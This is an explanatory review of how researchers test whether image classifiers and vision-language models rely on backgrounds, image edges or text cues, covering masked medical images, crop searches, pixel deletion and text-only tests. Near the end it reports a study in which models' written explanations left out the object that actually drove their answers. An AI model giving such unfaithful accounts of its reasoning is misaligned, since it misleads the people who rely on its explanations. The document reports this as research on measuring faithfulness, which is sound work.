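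If the attacker can instead change each cue by up to ε, the largest change is ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|), which is 2ε for both models. Using the background then protects the model only if the background cue varies more than the object cue. If it varies three times as much, a weight of 1/3 has the same effect as a weight of 1 did before, and the largest change falls to 1.33ε. This fits the weaker effect in the networks with the per-pixel limit.

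Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, and in Xiao's results the less accurate networks tended to have larger gaps. Moayeri's team therefore compared each network's accuracy on new kinds of pictures with its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Adversarially trained networks kept about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary ones on blurred or noisy pictures, which leave object and background together, but a smaller proportion on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Lower overall accuracy would not produce that difference, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of its objects.

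The result also matters for Hard ImageNet because its 15 classes were selected using an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network might have produced a somewhat different list.

### Skin photographs with the lesion covered

In medical images, the region that doctors examine is often well defined, so researchers can cover it and check whether a model can still make the diagnosis. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) did this for melanoma, a skin cancer, using 2,594 photographs from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

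They removed the medical evidence in stages. First they blackened the lesion but left its outline. Then they covered it with a black box to hide the irregular border. Finally, they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture, about 70% of the area, to hide the lesion's size. At each stage they trained and tested new networks on pictures with the same covering, so these are retrained tests.

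A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with a neutral background, replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of all training pictures. The table gives AUROC in per cent, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The networks for the Atlas columns were trained on ISIC pictures.

| What the network could see | ISIC | ISIC, neutral background | Atlas | Atlas, neutral background |
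|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Skin and lesion's outline | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Skin around a black box | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Skin around the enlarged box | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

As a check, the team trained a network on completely black pictures, and it scored 50%. With the enlarged box, the networks scored 71%, more than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had reached in an earlier study. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis, but it does show that 71% is a substantial score for networks that cannot see the lesion.

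The neutral-background results cast doubt on the 2019 paper's conclusion that the pictures with the enlarged box contain no medical information. In the last two rows of those columns, the picture should contain only a black box on an average background, yet the networks scored between 59.8% and 67.2%. These scores probably come from the box's size and position. Melanomas are usually larger than harmless lesions, and a lesion too big for the enlarged box received a bigger one. On ISIC, the score with the enlarged box is 21 points above chance when the real skin is visible and 10 points above chance without any skin, so perhaps half of the 21-point margin comes from the box. The share may be higher on the Atlas, although a program drew the outlines there and may have left parts of some lesions visible.

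The rest must come from the skin or from marks on the picture. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven possible sources by hand: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel used in the examination, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could detect all seven even with 90% of the picture covered, but none was strongly correlated with cancer. The researchers think the networks may combine several weak cues or, more probably, use differences in equipment that people can't see. They also say the skin around a lesion may contain real medical evidence.

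### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained new models on masked images and also tested already trained models on altered images without retraining them. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, on X-rays with the lungs removed, and on the lungs alone. The masks followed either the lungs' outline or a box around both lungs, which also includes most of the area between them.

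Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole box removed scored at least 0.74 AUROC on every condition. The team also used each patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray to calculate a stronger baseline than guessing. This baseline reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The networks beat it on all five conditions, so they used information in the margins of the X-rays beyond signs of those three facts.

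In the frozen-model test, networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, again for all five conditions. When the images showed only the lungs, cropped along their outline, some scores were near or below chance. Those scores rose considerably when the team left the whole box around the lungs visible.

Two other factors explain part of what looks like strong shortcut reliance. First, some of the evidence lies outside the lungs' outline, since the heart sits between the lungs and effusion collects around them. Second, lungs on a black background are an unfamiliar kind of image. The team compared a network's internal descriptions of the masked and whole X-rays, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical in direction. The similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed and only 0.76 with the lungs alone.

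Sourget and colleagues tested whether a radiology resident with five years of experience could still make diagnoses from masked X-rays by showing him 75 images, some whole and some masked. In the images without the lungs, he identified 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. He also had difficulty with the whole X-rays, partly because he didn't know the direction in which they were taken. His results make it less likely that the networks' scores came from visible medical signs, but a single reader is weak evidence.

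#### A shortcut on the object itself

The same team tested networks for glaucoma, an eye disease, on 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and comparing the disc with the hollow at its centre. The networks correctly relied on the disc. They scored 0.68 on whole photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box-shaped area around the disc removed as well.

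The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in images of glaucoma patients. Even the smallest enlargement raised the score of the networks trained on the disc alone to 1.0. Sourget and colleagues conclude that the networks use the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. A perfect score after such a small change could also mean that the networks reacted to the new rim of tissue around the disc. In either case, removing the disc could not have revealed the problem, because that removes the misleading cue along with the disc's real evidence.

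#### Tests on images from elsewhere

If a network relies on marks or equipment specific to one hospital, its accuracy should fall at another. Sourget and colleagues tested all their chest networks on 22,004 whole X-rays from a different collection, ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on images without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, close to guessing, as the team had expected. Those trained on the box around the lungs scored 0.51 to 0.67, and those trained on whole X-rays scored 0.56 to 0.72. Removing the surroundings from the training images therefore did not make the networks work better on X-rays from elsewhere.

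The test was unfair to the networks trained on masked X-rays, since their training included no whole X-rays. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found no general benefit from training on the lung region alone. At British National Health Service hospitals, networks trained this way did marginally worse than those trained on whole X-rays, though two of them did marginally better on international data.

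The study attributes the loss to removing shortcuts such as written annotations at the edge of the X-ray. That can only be right if the annotations were also informative at the new hospitals. The same may be true of the skin networks, which scored as well on the Atlas as on ISIC when given the enlarged box. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share the same bias.

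## Crops that keep the object, and the search for the worst one

A model that relies on the object should still name it when a crop removes most of the background. A tester can choose crops in advance by a fixed rule, such as always cutting along the box around the animal, or search many crops for one on which the model fails. A fixed rule produces an error rate that other testers can check. A search finds failures faster, but they are harder to interpret.

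### Animals at new camera locations

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share nearly the same background, and no photographer centres the animal. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 such pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest to test whether classifiers recognise familiar animals in unfamiliar places.

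Each location has its own mix of species, so a network can narrow down the animal by recognising the place. The team trained its networks on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested them on odd-day pictures from the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations. The odd-day test works like an ordinary held-out test set because it contains the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

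One network learned from whole pictures. Another, of the same design, learned from crops cut along boxes that paid workers had drawn around the animals. These were their error rates on pictures with animals in them:

| Input | Known locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Animal box | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

How much the boxes reduced the networks' sensitivity to location depends on the measure. The gap in error rate between familiar and new locations fell by almost half in percentage points, but the relative increase in errors grew from 115% to 140%. Moving to new locations multiplied the odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) by 3.0 for whole pictures and 2.7 for boxes. Boxes made the task much easier at all locations, probably in part because the animal filled more of the input, but they did little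 to make the networks less sensitive to a change of place.

A box still contains some background around the object, along with the lighting, the viewing angle and the look of the camera's flash. Any of these could explain the remaining difference. Because the box network was trained on boxes, this is a retrained test, and it doesn't show how heavily the whole-picture network relied on the background.

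Cropping to the animal was still useful. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled pictures from each new region.

The 2018 experiment also includes an early example of using the correct label to choose among a model's predictions. The cameras took up to five frames each time something triggered them. The team counted a sequence as correct if the model classified any of its frames correctly, which lowered the error rates for boxes to 5.5% and 12.1%. A biologist could not reach those rates in the field, because picking out the correctly classified frame requires already knowing the species.

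### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, made the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. They resized each picture so that its shorter side had a set length, divided it into a three-by-three grid, and cut a 224-by-224-pixel square centred on each cell. Where the square was larger than the picture, black padding filled the rest. They repeated this for 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels, which gave 36 × 9 = 324 crops per picture.

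The team ran six existing networks on these crops without further training, and counted a picture as correctly classified if at least one of the 324 answers was right. The results for four of them on ImageNet, with its original labels, were:

| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 crops | Best of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
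| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 75.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

The paper's headline figure, 98.91%, is the vision transformer's score, counting an answer as correct if it matches either the original label or one from a later relabelling of the same pictures.

These scores are upper bounds on the accuracy of a real system that zooms before it answers. Suppose a network answers "plastic bag" for 323 crops of a picture and "goldfish" for one. If the label is "goldfish", the picture counts as correct, but a user without the label would have no reason to prefer that crop over the others. How far a real system falls below the bound depends on how well it chooses crops.

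Taesiri and colleagues also tried combining the answers from zoomed-in crops, which needs no label. This raised accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but lowered it on sketches and artistic renditions of objects.

The 32.4% in the last row of the table assumes that all 324 guesses are different. Independent random guesses would sometimes repeat, and would include the right class for about 28% of pictures. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so 324 guesses could cover all of them, and the corresponding baseline is 100%. ResNet-50 reached only 66.7% there because it often gives the same answer for different crops of a picture, so 324 crops amount to far fewer than 324 independent attempts.

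With its best crop, AlexNet, a network from 2012, comes close to the accuracy that networks from 2022 reach with one crop. The team sees this as support for the idea that newer networks owe much of their progress to picking the right region. But AlexNet gets 324 attempts and the newer networks get one, so the comparison shows that this explanation is possible, not that it is correct.

Framing alone causes many errors. ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of ImageNet pictures with the standard crop, but it classified most of those correctly with at least one other crop. So a wrong answer on one crop is weak evidence that the network cannot recognise the object. Getting the best crop right is also weak evidence that it can, because that crop did not have to contain the object. In a picture of a goldfish, for example, a crop showing only water would count as a success if the network labelled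 it "goldfish".

Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of every network trained on ImageNet, partly because objects tend to be in the middle, but it did not help CLIP. ResNet-50 went from under 1% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues say that CLIP works best at a scale that leaves enough background around the object, and does poorly on tight crops. CLIP may depend on the background, or it may have learned from web pictures that are rarely so tightly framed, and the drop in accuracy would be the same in either case.

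### The smallest crop that people recognise

The search for the most revealing crop began with human vision. The vision researcher Shimon Ullman and his colleagues wanted to find the smallest piece of a picture in which people can still name the object. Testing every piece on people would take far too long, so they used a tree search:

1. Show a crop to a group of people.
2. If at least half of them name the object, make five slightly reduced versions, by cutting the crop down or lowering its resolution.
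3. Show each reduced version to new people, and continue from every version that at least half of them recognise.
4. Stop when people recognise a crop but none of its five reduced versions. That crop is a minimal image.

Each person saw only one crop from any picture, because someone who has seen a larger crop already knows what a smaller one shows. The experiments therefore needed many participants, over 15,000 according to Ullman's lecture slides.

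Recognition often drops sharply at the last cropping step. In *Minimal Images Class*, Ullman gives pairs of crops that look much alike but differ widely in how many people recognised them. In one pair the rates were 93% and 3%, and in another they were 88% and 14%. This difference, called the recognition gap, averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms run on the same crops. The researchers concluded that people use features which the algorithms lack.

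Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) objected in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that the crops had been chosen for their effect on people. They ran a similar search with a network in place of the participants. At each step they kept the reduced version for which the network's probability of the right class was highest, stopping when that probability was below 50% for every reduced version. On the pictures from the original study, the network's average gap was 0.99.

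The two averages are not on quite the same scale, since one compares shares of people and the other compares a single network's probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1. Even so, a search for the place where recognition fails will find a sharp drop in whichever system it searches, and another system will usually show a smaller drop there.

A later study, *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, also searched for the smallest patches that networks still classify correctly. Its other experiments suggest that the features networks need for reliable recognition mostly cover no more than 4% to 5% of the image, even in a dataset with little texture. If so, small crops can preserve much of what a convolutional network uses.

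### Crops that flip after a one-pixel shift

A network can classify thousands of crops in the time a person needs for one, so a tester can use a complete grid of crops instead of the tree. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) did this for 500 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, Inception and ResNet.

They set the side of a square crop to a fixed share of the picture's shorter side and ran the network on the crop at every position. For a picture of 375 by 500 pixels and a share of 20%, the side is 75 pixels, and by the paper's count there are (375 − 75) × (500 − 75) = 300 × 425 = 127,500 positions. The resulting map records, for each position, whether the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers.

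The team then compared neighbouring entries. A crop is fragile if its result flips, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, after a change that a person would hardly notice. The change either shifts the crop by one pixel or shrinks it to a square within the old one, two pixels shorter on each side. The strict version of the test requires every possible shift, or every possible shrink, to flip the result, while the loose version requires only one.

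At the 20% size, almost 8% of crops were fragile for ResNet under the loose shrink test, and about 0.4% under the strict test. In the 375-by-500 picture, those rates would mean about 10,000 and 500 fragile crops, respectively. Larger crops were more stable, but almost 2% still flipped under the loose test when the side was 80% of the picture's shorter side. In that picture, such a crop would be 300 pixels wide, and the shrink would remove a strip or two along its edges.

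Shrinking a crop corrected a wrong answer about as often as it made a right answer wrong. Many fragile crops therefore probably lie close to the border between two results, where any small change can flip the result. A flip can be as small as the right class slipping from fifth place to sixth, but many were larger. For 40 fragile crops and their slightly changed versions, the network's confidence in the right class differed by an average of 56 percentage points.

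The team showed the same 40 pairs to people, with separate groups of 20 for the two versions. People's success rates differed between the versions by 14.5 points on average. The network looks far more fragile than people, but the search had selected the crops for their effect on networks. The comparison therefore has the same weakness that Funke and colleagues found in the original study of minimal images.

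#### Moving the crop and moving the object

Other researchers had shown that a network's prediction can change when an object moves slightly within the frame. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether fragile crops are just another case of this effect.

Their test used pooling, a step in which a network keeps only the strongest response to each feature within an area. If the area covers the whole picture, the network registers that a feature is present but not where, so moving an object should make no difference. The team trained versions of a small network on CIFAR-10 with pooling areas of different sizes, then pasted pictures reduced to 12 pixels on a black background and moved them one pixel at a time. These moves changed the answer 75% of the time with small pooling areas, but only 10% of the time with the largest.

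For crops of 12 pixels, the largest pooling area reduced the share of fragile crops by only about 10%, and about 65% remained fragile. This is because pooling makes a network insensitive to where things are but cannot make up for lost pixels. Moving an object on a black background leaves its pixels the same, whereas moving a crop removes a column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the other.

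This is good evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes, at least in that network. The rates do not apply to larger pictures, because one pixel is a twelfth of the width of such a crop.

The team also ruled out the resizing program as the cause, because crops that already had the network's input size gave the same results. Adding small crops to the training pictures reduced the number of fragile crops, as did standard methods against overfitting, but many remained.

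Fragile crops usually lay within the object's boundaries, though some contained only background. A flip on a crop full of fur is not evidence about the network's use of context. A correct answer on a background crop might mean the network has linked that background to the class, but if the answer becomes wrong after a one-pixel shift, it may equally have been an accident. The three networks date from 2016 or earlier, so their flip rates should not be taken as estimates for current models.

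### Deleting pixels one at a time

A search does not have to keep to rectangles. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that alone makes a network confident of its answer. They found it by backward deletion:

1. Start with the whole picture and the network's answer.
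2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, and record the network's confidence in that answer.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, and note the order in which they went.
5. Starting from the pixels that lasted longest, put pixels back until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%.

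A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), but deleting them one by one in this way takes about 525,000 runs of the network. For ImageNet, the team used a faster version that estimates the effect of all pixels at once and masks many of them together.

On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to reach 99% confidence. To people these sets look like scattered dots. The team then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every picture and masked the other 95%. For a network called ResNet18, the results were:

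| Pixels kept | Who classifies them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | The original network | 95.2% |
| 5%, chosen by deletion | The original network | 94.8% |
| 5%, chosen at random | The original network | 10.1% |
| 5%, chosen by deletion | Another copy of the network | 25.8% |
| 5%, chosen by deletion | Networks trained on such pictures | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | Networks trained on such pictures | 51.3% |

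Four people tried to classify pictures from pixels chosen by deletion. The networks had classified these pictures confidently, but the people were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The difference between the second and third rows shows how much the search matters. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and deletion searches for a choice that this particular network classifies confidently. A copy that differed only in its random starting point usually did not classify the same pixels confidently. The chosen pixels are thus mostly specific to one network, as one would expect from fragility, whereas a cue that every network learns from the dataset should carry over better.

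Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, because new networks trained on them do as well as the original did on whole pictures. But the new networks may instead be learning to infer the original network's answer from the arrangement of the surviving pixels. The original network had seen the whole picture, including the object, when the deletion began, and its answer determined which pixels survived. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random. There, 5% of a picture is enough for a network to be right about half the time, but those pixels come from the object as well as the background.

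The ImageNet results look more like shortcuts that a person can name. A network called Inception v3 needed, on average, 9% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and the remaining pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate's outline and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, they were concentrated along the edges of the image.

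Some of that concentration may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster version also favoured the edges, while the slower version had found other sets of pixels that were just as sufficient. The team had already traced one cluster along the bottom border of the CIFAR-10 images to how its program broke ties.

Even a perfect method can find a sufficient set that isn't necessary. If the bamboo alone yields "giant panda" with 90% confidence, the panda alone might too.

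### Searching through a simpler model

A full search on the target model can be slow, and an outside auditor may have access only to the model's answers. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, therefore searched a simpler model first and used the results to test the target model.

Their simpler model, or proxy, was a BagNet, the type of network Funke and colleagues had used for their search. It scores each small patch of a picture separately and averages the scores, so the contribution of every patch is known exactly, unlike in an ordinary convolutional network.

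The team used pictures from a car driving through traffic, reduced to 100 by 160 pixels. Both networks had to decide whether a picture contained a car. The network under test, a ResNet-50, was right on 97.5% of the test pictures, and the BagNet, with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, on 97.0%. People had already marked what every pixel in the dataset showed, which allowed the search to run automatically:

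1. Select the patches with the highest "car" scores, the top 1% over all test pictures.
2. Discard every patch that contains part of a car. What remains are patches of other things that the BagNet treats as strong signs of a car.
3. Copy each of these patches to 198 positions in the picture it came from, one at a time, and run the ResNet-50 on the results.

Many of the patches showed buildings, plants or roadside obstacles such as rubbish bins or a kerb. After the copying, the ResNet-50 detected a car in 20% of the car-free pictures in this set, up from 10%. For the BagNet, which had supplied the patches, the rate rose from 37% to 65%.

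Copying a patch creates artificial edges, which might mislead a network by themselves. The team therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen car-free patches, with the original patches with their pixels shuffled, and with patches filled with their average colour. The original patches caused clearly more errors than the random ones, which in turn caused more than the shuffled and single-colour patches. So most of the effect comes from the content of the patches, and a small part comes from the edges.

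The patch's position also mattered. The ResNet-50 was most easily misled by patches in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually are, especially on the side of the oncoming traffic. Patches above street level had almost no effect.

A proxy can also point to a cue that the other model does not use. Funke and colleagues had networks decide whether a line drawing contained a closed outline. A BagNet was right almost 90% of the time, and a ResNet-50 was right 99.95% of the time. The BagNet had learned that a loose end on a short line indicates an open outline, because the distracting lines in the training drawings were all longer. On new drawings with some short distracting lines, the BagNet failed but the ResNet-50 still did well, so the ResNet-50 had not depended much on the loose ends.

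Rosenzweig's team guarded against this by testing every patch on the ResNet-50 itself. No similar check exists for cues the proxy cannot detect. A BagNet with small patches cannot represent a cue that depends on the layout of the whole scene, so the search will not find it.

### How often a search succeeds by chance

The more crops a search tries, the likelier it is to find a failure, even in a good model. As in Xiao's search for the most damaging background, if each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

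1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a model that is wrong on only 2% of object-keeping crops, a search over 100 crops per image finds a failure in 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% of images. The table gives the share of images with at least one failure for other cases:

| Failure rate per crop | 10 crops | 100 crops | 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 80% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 99.9% |

The result in the lower right corner comes from a model that is right 98% of the time. In the zoom study, by contrast, one right answer among 324 was enough.

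Real crops of one image are not independent, because they overlap and a crop that fails often has neighbours that fail too. If the 100 crops formed ten groups whose members always failed together, the search would amount to ten attempts and find failures in 18% of images rather than 87%. Besides the worst crop, the tester therefore needs the failure rate over all the crops and some idea of how the failures cluster to estimate how often the search would find a failure by chance.

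Judging models by their worst crop can even make a model that relies on a shortcut look much safer than one that doesn't. In the cows and camels example, suppose that 5% of the animals are on unusual ground and that every crop keeps the animal and some of the ground. A model that decides only by the ground is right on every crop of the ordinary images and wrong on every crop of the unusual ones, so the search finds a failure in 5% of images. A model that decides by the animal, but makes random errors on 2% of crops, fails on at least one crop in 87% of images.

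### From a failure to a shortcut

An isolated failure shows that the model is fragile on that crop, but not what the model relied on, because either a shortcut or an accident can cause such a failure. The two differ in how the model performs on nearby crops and in other pictures.

Suppose a search through photographs of cows finds 200 crops in which the cow is plainly visible but the model's answer is wrong. If the cause is fragility, shifting the crop by a few pixels will change most of the answers again, and the wrong answers will be spread over many classes. If the model relies on the ground, the failures should persist as long as the sand stays in view. Most of the wrong answers should be "camel", and sand should be more common in these crops than in the cow crops the model got right.

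Even a clear pattern of this kind comes from crops that the search selected, but it gives the tester a specific prediction to check on new photographs without any search. The tester could cut one crop from each new picture by a fixed rule that keeps the cow the same size in every crop, and compare accuracy on sand with accuracy on grass. If the model is right on 95% of the cows on grass and 60% of those on sand, chance in the search cannot explain the difference. Pictures on sand might still be harder for another reason, such as glare. The tester could check this by changing the ground behind the same cow.

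The patches from the traffic pictures meet part of this standard. In a network that had not been used to find them, they pushed the answer towards a predicted class more often than random patches did. But the test returned each patch to the picture it came from, so it does not show how well a particular rubbish bin would mislead the network on another street.

By comparison, the network's reliance on bamboo is still a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher could collect new photographs of bamboo without pandas, pandas without bamboo, and other animals among bamboo. If the network relies on bamboo, it should label photographs of bamboo alone "panda" more often than photographs of other foliage, and it should call some of the other animals pandas.

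## Crop and missing-image tests for models that answer questions about pictures

Unlike the classifiers in the earlier tests, a vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, and writes its answer in words. It processes the picture in four steps:

1. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and describes each one with a list of numbers, called an image token.
2. The encoder's layers update every token using the others. The token for a patch of grass can therefore pick up information about the cow next to it.
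3. A smaller network converts the image tokens into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model receives the image tokens together with the question. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, writes one piece, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

For these models, context includes the text as well as the background of the picture, and no crop can remove cues in the text. A model can guess "red" from the question "What colour is the fire engine?" without using the picture. Some answers are also common whatever the question's exact wording. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) capped each answer's share at 10% because "white" was the answer to so many of the colour questions in their training data. In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options can also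 be a cue if the right one is often in the same place.

### Answering without the picture

The simplest way to find cues in the text is to remove the picture and keep the question. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with seven open models on three benchmarks. POPE asks whether a particular object is in the picture, MME asks yes-or-no questions on a wider range of subjects, and A-OKVQA asks questions that also need general knowledge.

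| Benchmark | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94–98% | 50–57% |
| MME | 79–92% | 50–56% |
| A-OKVQA | 77–90% | 38–51% |

Lan and colleagues describe all the scores without the picture as near chance. That is true for yes-or-no questions, but A-OKVQA has four options per question, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. If they used those options, the models answered correctly from the text alone one and a half to two times as often as guessing would.

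Controls from October 2026 show why a model's score without the picture has to be compared with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Researchers tested models on thirteen types of question about computer-generated 3D objects, most of them built from 10 to 15 blocks. Removing the images lowered accuracy substantially on several types of question and hardly at all on others. Where accuracy held up, the models were sometimes giving the same answer every time. Without images, all three models in the control said that every object had three visible floors, which was right 43% of the time. On a task about connected colours they always answered 0, which was right 51% of the time. Twelve open models that received the images averaged only 53% to 56% on that task, so their scores are little evidence that they used the images.

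The order of the options had an even larger effect. In one version of a block-counting task, the correct answer was always the third of five options, and one model scored 100% without images by choosing the third option every time. In the tasks where the researchers shuffled the options, always choosing the same position scored at most 37% or 51%, depending on the task.

Other questions do need the image. One task is to count the blocks of each colour in each of a hundred different objects, and no single answer is right for all of them. People got all the numbers right 93.3% of the time, while the best model did so 7.2% of the time.

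### Deleting image tokens

Lan and colleagues also removed part of the visual information. They ran POPE as usual up to the third step, then deleted randomly chosen image tokens before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-12B, showed no steady decline, and both scored slightly higher than normal with 25% of the tokens gone.

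These models do use the picture, since accuracy on POPE falls to about 50% without it. The more likely explanation is that the remaining tokens still contain what the model needs. Suppose the encoder produces 576 tokens and the question is about a baseball glove that covers 5% of the picture, or about 29 tokens. The chance that a random deletion of 75% removes all 29 is roughly

0.75²⁹ ≈ 0.0002

or one in several thousand. On average, about seven of the glove's tokens survive. Only very small objects are likely to disappear. One that covers four tokens would lose all of them about 32% of the time.

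Even deleting exactly the glove's tokens might not remove all information about the glove. Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder has already mixed information between patches by then, so neighbouring tokens may contain traces of the glove. They also found that tokens from different parts of the picture became more alike in the deeper layers of an encoder. A crop or a mask avoids this problem because it removes pixels before the encoder processes them.

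Blackening 75% of the picture's area lowered POPE accuracy by 14 to 19 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 94% to 76%, several times the loss from deleting 75% of the tokens.

Lan and colleagues consider even this drop small for such heavy damage. But if an object was never in the picture, "no" is still the correct answer after part of the picture is blackened. If half the questions have the answer "no", a model that answers "yes" only when the object is visible gets all of those right. To score 77% overall, it needs to detect the object in only 54% of the pictures that contain it. Many objects would still be partly visible with a quarter of the picture left, so a score of 77% does not show that a model is guessing from the scene.

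### Removing the object in the question

For a more direct test, the team took POPE questions whose answer was "yes" and used detection and segmentation programs to locate the object in each image. They then blacked out either the object's pixels or the whole box around it. In another version, the image generator Gemini 3 replaced the object with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of questions that each model still answered "yes".

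| Model | Original picture | Object black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two columns with black areas are hard to interpret because a person who saw a glove-shaped hole at the end of a player's arm might also say there was a glove. Replacing the object is a better test because "no" is then clearly the right answer.

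The baseline for the last column is how often the models say "yes" about objects that were never in the picture. If half of POPE's questions have the answer "no", the models' overall accuracy implies a rate of 1% to 9%. After the program replaced the object, the rate was 27% to 63%. The rest of the scene therefore seems to make "yes" much more likely, just as the background influenced image classifiers. But some of these answers may be correct, because a picture can contain a second glove that the program did not replace.

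The team also recorded how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other:

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Here p is the probability the model gives each answer. The margin is zero when the model has no preference. The margin was highest for the original pictures, lower after every edit to the object, and close to zero without a picture. An edit could therefore weaken a model's support for "yes" without changing its answer.

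When the team removed the picture and added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. When the team instead covered the picture with heavy noise, two of the models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, chose "unknown" for about four questions in five.

Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should measure accuracy and also test whether a model's predictions change appropriately when the visual evidence changes. They plan to build a benchmark that can be solved only from visual evidence.

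#### Checking for the effects of editing

An edited picture can also change an answer because it looks odd. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a control for this. Eight open models answered questions about pairs of pictures that differed by one object, which an editing program had removed and painted over. For the control, the same program processed pictures with the instruction to leave their content alone. The researchers measured the effect on the answers as

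shift = ½ × Σ |pₖ(original) − pₖ(edited)|

where pₖ is the probability of answer option k. The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other options. Removing an object produced larger shifts than the control did, so side effects of the editing cannot explain the whole result. Three people also judged 60 of the pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgements the program had removed the right object.

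The models also had to explain their answers. Some explanations left out the removed object even though removing it had strongly shifted the answer, and others mentioned it when the shift was small. Explanations that a model wrote after answering matched the shifts better than reasoning it wrote beforehand. Removing the object is therefore a better way to test what a model relied on than asking the model.

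### Models that crop pictures themselves

Some vision-language models can request crops while they work on an answer. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and a program adds an enlarged crop of that region to the model's input, alongside the full picture. The model then continues writing and can request more crops before it answers.

A reader who sees a sensible crop followed by a correct answer may assume that the crop led to the answer. A tester can check this by intercepting the model's request for the crop and returning a different image.

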